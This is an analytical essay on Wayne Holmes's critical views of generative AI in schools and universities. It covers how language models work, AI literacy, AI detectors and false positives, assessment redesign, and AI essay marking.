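# Wayne Holmes on generative AI and ChatGPT in schools and universities

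## Who is Wayne Holmes, and what has he said since ChatGPT appeared?

Wayne Holmes is Professor of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education at University College London (UCL). He studies how schools and universities use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they teach about it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued in talks, interviews, reports and papers that education is adopting such tools before anyone knows how they affect learning. He takes what he calls a critical studies perspective, asking who builds a technology, whom it serves and what it does to people, as well as whether it works.

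He also advises governments and international bodies. According to the Internet Governance Forum's profile *Wayne Holmes*, he has worked with the education ministries of Cyprus, Portugal and the UK, and he co-wrote UNESCO's guidance on AI and education (2021) and on generative AI (2023). He is a lead member of the Council of Europe expert group drafting a legal instrument on AI in education. Since about May 2025 he has shared a UNESCO Chair in the Ethics of AI and Education with Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University, as IRCAI's *Celebration of the 1st Anniversary of the UNESCO Chair on Ethics* (2026) confirms. (IRCAI is the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, a Slovenian centre under UNESCO's auspices.) His professorship is also fairly recent, since he still introduced himself as an associate professor in 2024. His institutional work complicates any account of his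 opinions, because the texts he co-wrote for UNESCO had to suit UNESCO as well as him.

### From enthusiast to critic

In the 2024 interview *In Conversation with Jen Ross and Wayne Holmes*, Holmes told Ross, who co-directs a centre for research in digital education at the University of Edinburgh, that the possibilities of educational technology had excited him at first and that he wrote his PhD on the subject. One early project used AI to give feedback to children who were learning fractions with an online exploratory tool. Holmes was standing behind a child at the computer when he saw a point where, as the teacher, he would have said something. The computer then displayed a message very close to the one he had in mind. He remembered thinking, "This is amazing, what these tools possibly can do."

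His enthusiasm wore off over roughly the next ten years. He told Ross that companies with many millions in funding were promising a great deal, with very little evidence that their products delivered it. There were hundreds of studies, perhaps thousands, but most were small, and the people who ran them had usually built or sold the tool being tested. Holmes wants what he calls independent evidence at scale, which he says does not exist.

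His second complaint was about what the studies measured. In a typical one, students take a test, use the tool and take a test again, perhaps alongside a control group. This design can detect a gain in scores, but not a change in the students' mental health, their relationship with the teacher or the teacher's professional standing. Holmes can therefore stand by his memory of the fractions lesson and still be a critic, because the success of a well-timed hint to one child doesn't show how a tool affects any of these. Asked whether he was still optimistic, he said he was on the fence. He also said that people portray him as a Luddite, which he denies being.

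### Generative AI and the AI that came before it

Generative AI (GenAI) is software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a written request. Holmes and Zhgenti (2024), in *Exploring the Ethics of Generative AI, Education, and Democracy*, stress that it is made up of several technologies, and that people who treat it as "only" a technology overlook the developers, funders and policymakers behind it. ChatGPT, the best-known example for text, uses a large language model, which builds text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to Holmes and Zhgenti, ChatGPT was new in November 2022 mainly because OpenAI had made the technology easy for the public to use.

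AI in education (AIED), meaning the use of AI for teaching, learning and running institutions, is decades older than ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education* (Holmes, 2023) described 24 types of AIED and named more than 150 applications. Adaptive tutoring systems have attracted the most research and money. They give the student some information, an activity and perhaps a quiz, then use the student's clicks and answers to choose what comes next, so each student takes a different path through the same material. Other programs hold a Socratic dialogue with the student or evaluate essays, and some that students never use draw up timetables or flag students at risk of failing. Most of these products do one educational job chosen in advance. ChatGPT was not designed for a particular syllabus or pupil, which is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions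 about older AIED to GenAI, or the reverse.

ChatGPT also reached classrooms by a different route from the earlier tools. Holmes told Ross that school managers usually brought in the earlier tools, though sometimes teachers or policymakers did. He made the same point in *The False Promise of AI in Classrooms*, a 2025 talk for IE Insights, the magazine of Spain's IE University. His examples of technology introduced from the top were online courses, learning management systems and interactive whiteboards. ChatGPT came from the bottom, when students and teachers simply started using it. Holmes called this "fascinating and frightening in almost equal measures".

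A school that buys a tutoring system can ask the seller for evidence before it signs. Schools had no such opportunity with ChatGPT, because there was no purchase to approve. GenAI now also reaches schools and universities through decisions made at the top. Holmes and Zhgenti count thousands of organisations that have launched products built on existing models, and in the IE talk Holmes described universities making decisions about GenAI in something close to panic.

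### 2023: living with the new tools

Holmes's first and friendliest statement was a column titled *This was not written by ChatGPT*, published in early 2023 by the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes distance education. The press was full of stories about cheating, a response he called predictable. He contrasted this with a German school that expected students to write essays with AI and then examine the AI's text critically, and with new UCL guidance that favoured supporting students and staff over prohibition. He also mentioned teachers who used ChatGPT to suggest lesson plans or simplify difficult ideas.

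In the column, Holmes warned that these tools understand nothing and often generate nonsense, and he wanted schools to rethink assessment. But he assumed that people would use the tools and advised them on how to do so. He signed off "with a little help from ChatGPT".

Holmes took a sharper line in his next piece, *Generative AI and Education*, which he wrote with Sopio Zhgenti and which the website Bot Populi published in July 2023. Zhgenti was a teacher studying for a master's degree in education and technology at UCL, according to her Bot Populi profile. She and Holmes argued that it is wrong to call any GenAI tool intelligent, because none understands the request or the reply, and that such tools cannot generate anything they have not ingested. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes replied, under the same title, that this last point is true of everyone, including students. He wrote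 that what matters is how a person or a system reconfigures what it has taken in, and he asked how teachers know that their students are not merely mimicking human responses. If recombining old material rules out understanding, Holmes and Zhgenti need a further reason to exempt people, and their argument as quoted does not include one.

Holmes's longest statement of that year was a report on AIED, which Education International published on 18 October. He wrote it on behalf of the organisation, a federation of teachers' unions and similar bodies with some thirty million members. Only a couple of pages cover GenAI, and the rest is mostly a survey of older tools. Holmes concluded that there was limited independent evidence at scale that any of the older tools was effective or safe, and that teachers should decide "whether and which" AI tools to use. Unions have an interest in a finding that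 AI should not replace teachers, so it helps that Holmes explained how he searched. His survey was broad but was not a systematic review. He followed references from earlier reports, added literature and web searches in English only, and found very few products from low-income countries.

Neil Selwyn also interviewed Holmes about the excitement over ChatGPT in *AI and education*, an undated episode of the Education Technology Society podcast. According to the programme notes, Holmes looked back over the hype and suggested where the field might go next. The episode also covered the distinct agendas that UNESCO, the OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe were beginning to push.

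### 2024: whether to adopt at all

The conversation with Ross is part of a series on AI in social science research by the National Centre for Research Methods, a British body that trains researchers. Near the end, she asked what questions researchers should ask themselves when adopting AI. Holmes replied, "The key question is should we be adopting AI in our work." He thought good uses might emerge in time, but judged the tools then available "more hazardous than they are beneficial" for the quality of research.

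This is very different from the column of the year before, though the column was about schools and universities in general, while Ross had asked about researchers' own work. Holmes had already treated adoption as an open question before 2024, since he wanted teachers to decide "whether" in the union report. He and Zhgenti did so again in a 2024 position paper in a new journal on AI and sustainable development. They described GenAI as a threat to democratic values and called for AI literacy that would let educators decide whether and how to use it. The clearest change is therefore between the column and nearly everything after it.

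Holmes was less stark in a talk at a school conference in Spain. According to Valencia International's undated account, *Wayne Holmes*, he recommended AI "in moderation" and called it an impressive tool.

His accounts of using ChatGPT for his own writing also differ. In the column, he recalled asking it for a first draft of a paragraph he had to write on a subject that was new to him. He kept none of its sentences word for word, but the draft inspired what he wrote and helped him past his writer's block. In 2024 he told Ross that he had decided to stop moaning about ChatGPT and try it for a report commissioned from him in January 2023. He paid the $20 a month and used it as well as he could, but he was soon getting "more and more angry", found it unhelpful and gave it up.

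Both accounts are about ChatGPT's first few months, and Holmes doesn't mention the other episode in either one. They seem compatible, since ChatGPT could draft a paragraph that gets a writer started and still be useless for a whole report. But the column alone suggests that Holmes is a cautious user, while the interview alone suggests that he tried the tool and rejected it.

Holmes told Ross about a third attempt, from a UNESCO conference a couple of weeks after ChatGPT's release. He asked ChatGPT to summarise each of seven speech transcripts according to a set of issues, and the results amazed him. Then he noticed that he had accidentally entered one transcript twice, and that its two summaries were completely different. He concluded that such a tool gives only one of hundreds of possible summaries, and that it may well miss what the reader cares about.

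This is the most informative of the three stories because the accident amounted to a small experiment, in which the same request with the same input produced different outputs. But there was only one pair of summaries, and two summaries can differ without either being wrong. All three trials also date from around ChatGPT's launch, so they are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### 2025 and 2026: slowing down

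In his earlier statements, Holmes had mostly said that evidence of benefit was missing. In the IE talk, he said that there was evidence of harm: students who use a large language model probably learn more quickly, but once someone takes it away they do less well than students who never had it. He named no study. He also said that AI does not save teachers' time, only moves their work from one task to another, and he asked for regulation and better AI literacy. The 2023 column had used UCL's guidance as an example of a cautious welcome, but in the talk Holmes said that universities, "including my own", were making decisions whose repercussions nobody knew.

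Holmes has produced much of his other recent work with others. In *Critical studies of artificial intelligence and education*, Holmes, Mouta and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 185 researchers, educators and policymakers from 56 countries and argued that critical work should move to the centre of the debate about AI in education. The paper has more than sixty authors, with Holmes first. The survey followed an online symposium on critical studies of AI and education, so it is a good guide to opinion in that field but not among teachers in general. In 2026 Holmes edited a handbook on the same subject, with contributions from 66 researchers in 18 countries, according to IRCAI's announcement of 9 July, *The Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education is published* (2026). He chose and assembled the chapters, but the views in them are their authors' own.

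Holmes's most recent interview on GenAI in schools, dated 18 May 2026, was with the team behind SELFIE, a European Commission tool that helps schools reflect on their use of digital technology. According to the team's summary, the European Commission's *Generative AI in education needs media literacy and critical thinking* (2026), Holmes wants schools to consider whether, when and on what terms to use GenAI, and recommends slowing down while research and guidance catch up. He is most wary of uses that make students over-reliant on GenAI for core learning tasks. He also fears that richer communities will keep human teaching while others get automated substitutes.

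The interviewers use their own wording throughout and close with a passage, labelled as their own view, that recommends their own tools. They write that Holmes "recommends slowing down", which fits what he had been saying himself for two years, but the phrase may not be his.

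## What does he want students and teachers to understand about language models?

Holmes thinks people misuse ChatGPT because they misunderstand how it produces text. He starts by explaining that it predicts the next word, and most of what he tells teachers and students about accuracy, opinion and trust follows from that.

### Predicting the next word

Suppose a pupil asks ChatGPT why the sky is blue. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. "Sunlight" might get a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. The software then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The reply ends when the software picks a special token that means "stop".

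In his 2023 report for the teachers' unions, Holmes compared the way these tools generate text to the autocomplete in email programs, on a much larger scale. He was right that they produce one word after another, but he wrote that they find each word "in their database of billions of words". A language model contains weights, not a database of words. Weights are numbers that developers set by training. A program gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to reflect grammar, facts, styles of writing and even some whole passages, but the model doesn't look sentences up. Holmes's column from earlier that year was more accurate. It described the tools as identifying correlations between words and generating further examples of them.

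A language model produces probabilities for the next token whatever the question is, so it can generate a fluent biography of someone who never existed. A student who mistakes the model for a database will expect it to return nothing when no entry matches the question.

Prediction is also only the first stage of training. Developers then ask people to compare answers, and they adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. In mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, the training rewards correct answers. Holmes described one part of this later work in the union report, writing that OpenAI employed thousands of workers, some for as little as $2 an hour, to identify offensive ideas and keep them out of ChatGPT's output. He thought the need for such guardrails undermined the whole approach. But later training can also make answers more accurate, which weakens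 the argument he went on to base on prediction.

### Right, wrong or only plausible

In a 2024 conversation with Ross, Holmes compared ChatGPT with a calculator. He said a calculator's output is either right or wrong. People sometimes press the wrong buttons, and part of learning to use a calculator is noticing when an answer is so odd that they must have done so. He said earlier AI that read handwriting was also either right or wrong, since it was given a letter B and either output a B or didn't.

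Holmes said that large language models only predict the next word: "They're really not trying to be correct." Their training data is so large that the text they produce often matches reality and appears correct, and when it doesn't match, it appears incorrect. In Holmes's view the text is neither, and people who complain that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong have misunderstood it, because they are giving it an authority it doesn't have.

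This goes too far, because a sentence that gives the freezing point of water as 0°C is true whatever process produced it. Holmes can fairly make the weaker claim that prediction doesn't guarantee truth. His handwriting example gives him little support, since a modern handwriting reader also uses learned weights to give each letter a probability. The difference is in the task, since a handwritten letter has one right reading and an essay question has many acceptable answers. But if someone asks a language model for 17 times 23, there is only one right answer. And where training has rewarded correct answers, how often the model gives them is no longer just a side effect of having a lot of data.

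The usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact is "hallucination". *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, traces hallucinations to next-word prediction and notes that they persist even when a tool has filters or can search the web. This supports Holmes's view of the cause. The word does not fit his account well, though, because it suggests a malfunction, whereas he thinks the same process produces both true and false sentences.

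According to the same article, though, filters and web search can make a tool more accurate. Holmes's argument is only about prediction, but students use the whole tool. His practical warning still applies, because some answers will still be false and may look just like the true ones. But a teacher who repeats the warning should add that the risk depends on how developers built the tool.

### One transcript, two summaries

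The random draw also explains why ChatGPT gave Holmes two different summaries of the transcript he entered twice. Suppose three words could come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two runs both produce the first word with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the second with probability 0.09 and the third with probability 0.04, so they match 38% of the time. If the next ten words were all independent draws of this kind, the runs would match on all ten with probability 0.38¹⁰, or about once in 16,000.

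In real text, one word often has nearly all the probability, as "Kingdom" might after "the United". The draws also aren't independent, because once two runs differ by a word, the probabilities for every later word change too. Developers can set the software to take the most probable token every time, which removes most of the variation. Under ordinary settings, though, two summaries of a long speech would probably not be identical.

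Holmes presumably meant that the summaries differed in content as well as wording, but both could still be accurate. If a speaker makes twelve points and a summary has room for four, two accurate summaries could have no point in common. Two colleagues summarising the same speech would also choose different points. A better test would be to run the same request perhaps twenty times, count how often each of the speaker's points appeared and how many statements the speaker never made, and do the same for summaries by people.

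The accident does support Holmes's point about selection, since a partly random process determined what counted as important even though his prompt had specified the issues. He told Ross that he had the same objection to automatic literature reviews, which don't draw on what he would consider important. He would accept such a tool "for a quick thing just to move on", but not for serious work.

### What beginners miss

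In the union report, Holmes asked readers to imagine using ChatGPT on a subject they know well. They would see at once how superficial the text was, what it left out and what it made up. A learner would probably see none of this and might take the text as definitive. Holmes and Zhgenti add that GenAI often produces believable explanations for its false outputs, so a student can't check an answer just by asking the tool to justify it.

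I find this the most durable part of his case.

It holds even if errors are rare. Rare errors may even be harder to catch, because a student who has checked twenty correct answers has little reason to check the next one.

The humanlike manner of the output makes this worse. In his *Discussion paper on Draft Recommendation on AI literacy* for the Council of Europe, Holmes (2025) argued that AI mimics human communication so well that people often credit it with human intentions or understanding. The European Commission's summary of his 2026 interview contrasts it with calculators and interactive whiteboards, which people don't mistake for a confident person. New users are the most likely to trust the output too much.

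Holmes also argues that a system that generates the most likely text will reproduce the most common opinions. If ChatGPT had existed in the 1950s, he wrote in the union report, it would have produced confident claims that smoking was good for people. He expects such tools to marginalise minority cultures further, to make everyone's writing more alike and perhaps to hold back innovation, which "always begins as a minority voice".

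The smoking example works well because researchers had already published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. A model trained on text from that decade could have included the evidence and still favoured the majority view. But a model's answer depends on the prompt, and a student who asked for the case against smoking might have got it. Later training also lets developers move a model's answers away from the most common opinion online, towards expert opinion or the company's own preferences. So students should also ask who chose the default answer, a question that suits Holmes's critical studies perspective.

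### Can they produce anything new?

Holmes and Zhgenti wrote in 2024 that GenAI "cannot generate novel ideas or solutions for real-world challenges" and can only regurgitate its training data in different ways. They had made a similar claim in 2023, and Downes replied that students, too, can only rework what they have taken in. The results of 2026 test the claim more directly.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two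 independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

No model could have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had one. Lean also rejects any step that doesn't follow, however convincing it looks, so the output is right or wrong in the same way Holmes said a calculator's is.

Alpöge guided the approach, but by his own account, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, Claude far outpaced him near the end. That counts against crediting the new ideas to him alone. The proof does use published results, but so do human proofs, and Downes's point is strong here. If recombining known mathematics can yield a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859, then it can yield something new.

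A second case came in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. This evidence is less clear because, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had reported progress with Alpöge only hours earlier, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. The Riemann proof still refutes the general claim that GenAI can only regurgitate. Holmes and Zhgenti could defend a narrower claim about practical and social problems, where no program can check the answer, but they would need evidence for it.

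### Do they understand anything?

Holmes has said since 2023 that language models don't understand, although he allowed in his column that this might change, writing that AI could not "(yet?)" easily replicate understanding and critical thinking.

A proof can't settle the question, because people mean different things by "understand". In one sense, understanding an idea means being able to apply it to new cases, draw out its consequences and find mistakes in it. By that standard, Claude's part in the Riemann proof is strong evidence of at least some mathematical understanding. In another sense, understanding requires conscious experience, or a connection between words and the things they stand for. In the best-known argument of this kind, published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and so produces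 sensible replies without understanding them. Critics answer that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand.

Holmes seems to have the second sense in mind, as the union report pairs understanding with consciousness. If so, no mathematical result could prove him wrong, but his claim is also much less useful to a teacher who wants to know what the tools can do. His mistake in 2024 was to infer from a lack of understanding that GenAI couldn't produce novel ideas. Either Claude has the relevant kind of understanding or novelty doesn't require it.

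Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an odd case in which mathematicians could be certain that a proof was correct before they had a full readable explanation of why. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the Lean code and found no errors. He is also writing a human-readable guide to the proof, with help from Claude and other AI tools. The guide's 22 November version ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

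Downes's question about how teachers know that students aren't merely mimicking is harder for Holmes to answer than it looks. Teachers can't observe a student's understanding directly either, so they infer it from what the student writes and says. One reasonable answer is that this inference is more reliable with people. A student who can explain a difficult proof can almost certainly do simpler mathematics, but a language model's success at one task is a less reliable guide to how it will do on the next. However, this answer is about reliability, which tests can measure.

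The union report also stated that there was "little prospect" of genuinely intelligent AI, or artificial general intelligence, in the foreseeable future. If genuine intelligence requires consciousness, the forecast remains untested. But it was a poor guide to what AI would soon be able to do, because someone reading it in 2023 would hardly have expected the Riemann proof three years later.

### Three dimensions of AI literacy

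Holmes proposes AI literacy as the answer to these misunderstandings. The union report divided it into a technological and a human dimension, and by 2024 he and Zhgenti had added a practical one. His 2025 discussion paper defines the technological dimension as how AI works and how people might develop it, the practical dimension as how to use it effectively, and the human dimension as its impact on people, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

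Holmes puts the human dimension at the centre for three reasons. It reflects the Council of Europe's core values, other courses neglect it, and technical knowledge and practical skills soon date. The first reason will mainly persuade the Council of Europe, and the second justifies teaching the human dimension more, but not necessarily putting it above everything else. The third is the most interesting, and his own statements about novelty illustrate it. But they also show the risk of treating the technology as secondary. A student who has learned that AI can't produce new ideas will misjudge how it may affect research jobs, which are part of the human dimension. Holmes accepts that the dimensions depend on one another, and writes that nobody can use AI safely without some awareness of how the system works.

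The awareness he has in mind is less than technical competence. Few people need to write an algorithm, but everyone should know roughly how developers make one, what data it relies on and what biases it might introduce. The Council of Europe's policy brief *A three-dimensional AI literacy framework* acknowledges that a framework based on competences would give schools clearer goals and make assessment easier. It still prefers the three dimensions, though it accepts that they would require new materials and teacher training and might add to crowded curricula.

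In September 2026 the Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on AI literacy to its 46 member states, built on the three dimensions and giving particular weight to the human one. This is a considerable success for Holmes's framework, although the governments are responsible for the final text. An official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), lists as a principle that AI "lacks real understanding or agency". Schools that follow it would do better to teach this as a position that is still disputed.

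Holmes is critical of courses on writing prompts. In his discussion paper, he complains that they promote GenAI, rarely explain next-word prediction and seldom make clear what "effective" use means. He notes that a use that works in one lesson might leave students over-reliant later. He also told Ross that writing a decent prompt isn't "particularly challenging". *Guidelines for developing and promoting the human dimension for AI literacy*, by Holmes, Persson and colleagues, makes choosing when not to use AI a separate principle. The European Commission's summary of the 2026 interview likewise ranks judging when GenAI helps learning above mastering prompts.

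The ranking makes sense, because knowing how to write a good prompt doesn't help a student decide whether to do the work unaided. But judgment depends on some practical skill, since a person who uses a tool badly will underrate it. Judgment also goes out of date. A teacher who gave up on ChatGPT in early 2023, as Holmes did for his own writing, was judging a very different tool from today's.

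## What does he say about cheating and assessment?

Holmes doesn't treat cheating as the main problem with ChatGPT. In his 2023 column he called the newspapers' alarm predictable, but said teachers shouldn't ignore students who use AI to cheat. A year later, Holmes and Zhgenti wrote that homework and other writing done outside school were at risk. They couldn't see how students would use ChatGPT in an ordinary exam, where they usually have "no access to technology beyond a pencil". If a machine can do a credible job of a traditional assessment, they wrote, perhaps it is time to rethink what institutions assess and how.

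### What students do with AI

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveys students every year on their use of generative AI. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. Of these, 94% had used GenAI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. Only 12% had ever put AI-generated text directly into such work, up from 8% in the previous survey and 3% in the one before.

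The most common uses were getting an explanation of a concept (61%) and summarising an article (49%). A quarter of students had generated text and edited it before including it. Whether that is cheating depends on the rules and on how much they changed. Even the 12% isn't a cheating rate, because students were asked whether they had ever done it, some courses may allow it, and some students may not have admitted it.

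Holmes would probably worry about the 49% as much as the 12%. He told Ross that summarising a text is a pain and takes time, but that the process is "where the learning happens". He said the same about literature reviews. By this argument, a student who gets ChatGPT to summarise an article may break no rule and still skip the part that would have taught them something.

He told Ross he completely understood that some students, in some circumstances, need a shortcut. His warning was for those who want to become the best researchers they can. The purpose of the summary also matters. A student who uses summaries to choose five articles out of thirty and then reads those five closely probably loses very little.

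### Can software catch AI writing?

By early 2023, companies were selling AI detectors. Holmes predicted an "unwinnable arms race", in which each new generation of AI would overtake the detectors built to catch the previous one.

The American company Turnitin sells both plagiarism checkers and AI detectors. A plagiarism checker finds passages that match an existing text, which the teacher can then look at. A detector estimates from statistical patterns in the writing whether AI produced it, so the teacher has nothing to check the result against. Webb-Davies, who advises staff at the University of Oxford, points out in *The Question of AI Detection* that a false accusation therefore looks exactly like a correct one. The university endorses no detector for academic decisions.

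Turnitin's AI detector did better in a recent test than Holmes's prediction might suggest. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University ran 81 essays through the detector, and it flagged none of those that people had written alone. But it was poor at estimating how much of an essay AI had written. Its score was often too high when AI had written 15–40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had written 70–100%.

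Turnitin replied that the sample was small and artificial, and that the detector's scores did rise with the amount of AI text. It also said it tests the detector to keep false positives under 1%. Atamhenwan's study is too small to confirm that figure. Even if people had written all 81 essays and the detector had flagged none of them, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level.

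A 1% false-positive rate can also mislead, because the fewer students cheat, the larger the share of flagged students who are innocent. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. The detector catches 800 of those but also flags 1% of the 9,000 honest essays, which is 90, so about one in ten flagged students is innocent. If AI wrote only 200 of the essays and the detector catches 160, it also flags 98 honest ones, and 38% of the flagged students are innocent.

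Researchers disagree about whether these errors mainly affect people writing in a second language. Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, cites a Stanford study in which seven detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native English writers and almost none by native writers. The proposed explanation is that people writing in a second language use shorter sentences and a narrower vocabulary, which detectors associate with AI. But the study is from 2023, used only 91 essays by non-native writers and didn't test Turnitin. Researchers at ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE exam, reported in 2024 that detectors they had built using GRE essays showed no such bias. The bias seems to depend on the detector, so a university would need to test the one it uses.

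Few seem to do so. In July 2025 the ombudsman for students in England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI misconduct, and in three it upheld at least part of the complaint. One student, writing in a second language, had told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for such students. The panel did as much harm in this case as the software, though four selected cases can't show how often this happens.

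Aformeziem reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada dropped Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025 and that Curtin University in Australia did the same in January 2026.

Nelson's *In the AI arms race, teachers can use detection tools* argues for keeping detectors. Nelson, a senior director at Turnitin, has an obvious interest, but the article raises a real difficulty. It cites a survey in which only 26% of teachers felt able to spot AI writing, down from 42% in 2023. If a university switches its detector off and changes nothing else, teachers will go by instinct, which also produces false accusations. Nelson wants the score to start an honest conversation with the student. That is better than treating it as proof, although a student told that their essay scored 80% will probably feel accused.

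Webb-Davies supports Holmes's view of the arms race by arguing that the companies that build language models want natural, varied writing and have far more money than the companies that try to detect it. Atamhenwan's results show that detectors still have some success. But Holmes's advice applies whichever side is ahead. A university shouldn't punish a student because of a score it can't verify, even if the score is usually right.

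### Tasks that AI can't do

Holmes's own remedy in 2023 was to set tasks that need understanding and critical thinking, which he wrote AI could not "(yet?)" easily replicate.

For a while there was some evidence for this. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *How to spot when your learners use AI tools* describes how researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave the free version of ChatGPT the work for an aerospace engineering course. ChatGPT earned an A on structured mathematical questions but only 62% on open-ended ones. Its overall mark was 82%, just below the class average of 84.85%. One of the researchers, Melkior Ornik, planned to respond by setting more open-ended questions, much as Holmes had recommended.

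By late 2026 the remedy looked much weaker. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply from current theoretical physics. Each answer had to be unpublished, hard to guess and easy to check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly without human hints, at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it answered 46 correctly.

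One of the problems involves a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A person would have to find a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to do this. Astra got the problem right, but two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, the kind of mistake a teacher would recognize as copying without understanding.

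The study is a limited guide to coursework because it graded only final answers and gave each model one attempt. Chandra and colleagues also found that current models invent dull problems and are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the first proves too hard. Essays are different because they have no single answer to check. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, about 42% of students thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of arts and humanities students did.

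Still, supervisors often give problems like these to graduate students who are starting research. Chandra and colleagues now advise against this unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that leading models have nearly saturated the main physics benchmarks.

The remedy required tasks that students could do and AI couldn't. In subjects with checkable answers, nearly every student will now also fail to solve a problem that Astra can't solve. In essay subjects, students may still be able to do some things that AI can't, but a student who only wants to pass doesn't need AI to write a brilliant essay. Tasks that demand understanding are still worth setting because students learn from doing them, but a good answer produced without supervision no longer shows that the student understood anything.

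### Supervised assessment and its costs

Universities are therefore doing more assessment in person. Webb-Davies recommends a model developed by Danny Liu at the University of Sydney, which divides assessments into two "lanes". In one, staff supervise students in exams, presentations or oral examinations to establish what they can do. In the other, which is meant to help students learn, they work unsupervised and staff assume that they will use AI. Other universities ask students to submit work in stages or defend an essay in person. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65% of students said that assessment had changed significantly in response to AI.

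The two-lane model fits Holmes's argument quite well because it protects grades without AI detectors and leaves room for the slow work of summarising and drafting that he values. But students in the open lane can still skip that work, so the model does more to prevent cheating than to ensure that students learn.

Replacing the take-home essay is also expensive. Charles Knight, a reader of Aformeziem's article, compared the essay to a mass-produced hamburger and argued that universities avoid replacing it because of the cost. Aformeziem agreed that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student. Giving 300 students a 20-minute oral examination each takes 100 staff hours, or 200 with a second examiner, not counting scheduling. Aformeziem says 43% of English universities are forecasting deficits.

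Written exams are cheaper, but they can't test whether a student can plan and revise a long piece of work over several weeks. Holmes is unlikely to welcome a general return to them. In the union report he complained that standardised testing leads teachers to neglect what individual students need. He was harsher about e-proctoring, in which AI monitors people taking an exam remotely. He wrote that determined cheats get round it easily while honest students suffer stress and loss of privacy, and called it a clear case of using AI "to automate poor pedagogic practices". His two concerns conflict here, because the timed exam is among the assessments that AI threatens least.

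### Should AI set and mark the work?

Some teachers reacted to ChatGPT by using it to write assessment tasks and marking schemes. Holmes and Zhgenti objected that this reinforces the old forms of assessment when teachers could be rethinking them. They added that GenAI favours the most common ideas and that many of the easily available tools don't comply with data protection law. The point about common ideas matters more for marking schemes than for tasks. A teacher can improve a dull question, but a student who gives a good unusual answer may lose marks if the scheme lists only the usual ones.

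Holmes objects to AI marking mainly because of its effect on teachers. In the union report he argued that handing marking and professional judgement over to AI would devalue the teaching profession, and that automated grading would attract policymakers who want to save money. He also told Ross that he worries when people defend AI assessment as a cure for teachers' bias, because the systems have biases of their own.

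Evidence from 2026 supports him on the quality of AI marking. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems on more than 750 psychology essays from three UK universities. The systems gave the same degree class as human examiners between 35% and 65% of the time. They tended to mark the best essays too low and the worst too high, and they rewarded length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences. The match rate is hard to judge without knowing how often two human examiners agree. The preference for style is a clearer fault, since it would reward students for padding. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from research with the University of Melbourne.

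Queen Mary University of London's *EduMark AI* reports more favourable results. Its AI grades fell within 10% of the teachers' grades, and marking 40 lab reports took about 230 minutes instead of 610. These are the project's own figures, and if 10% means ten marks out of a hundred, it could move a student by a whole degree class. AI may be better at feedback than at grading. In the Cambridge study, staff and students struggled to tell AI comments from human ones of similar length.

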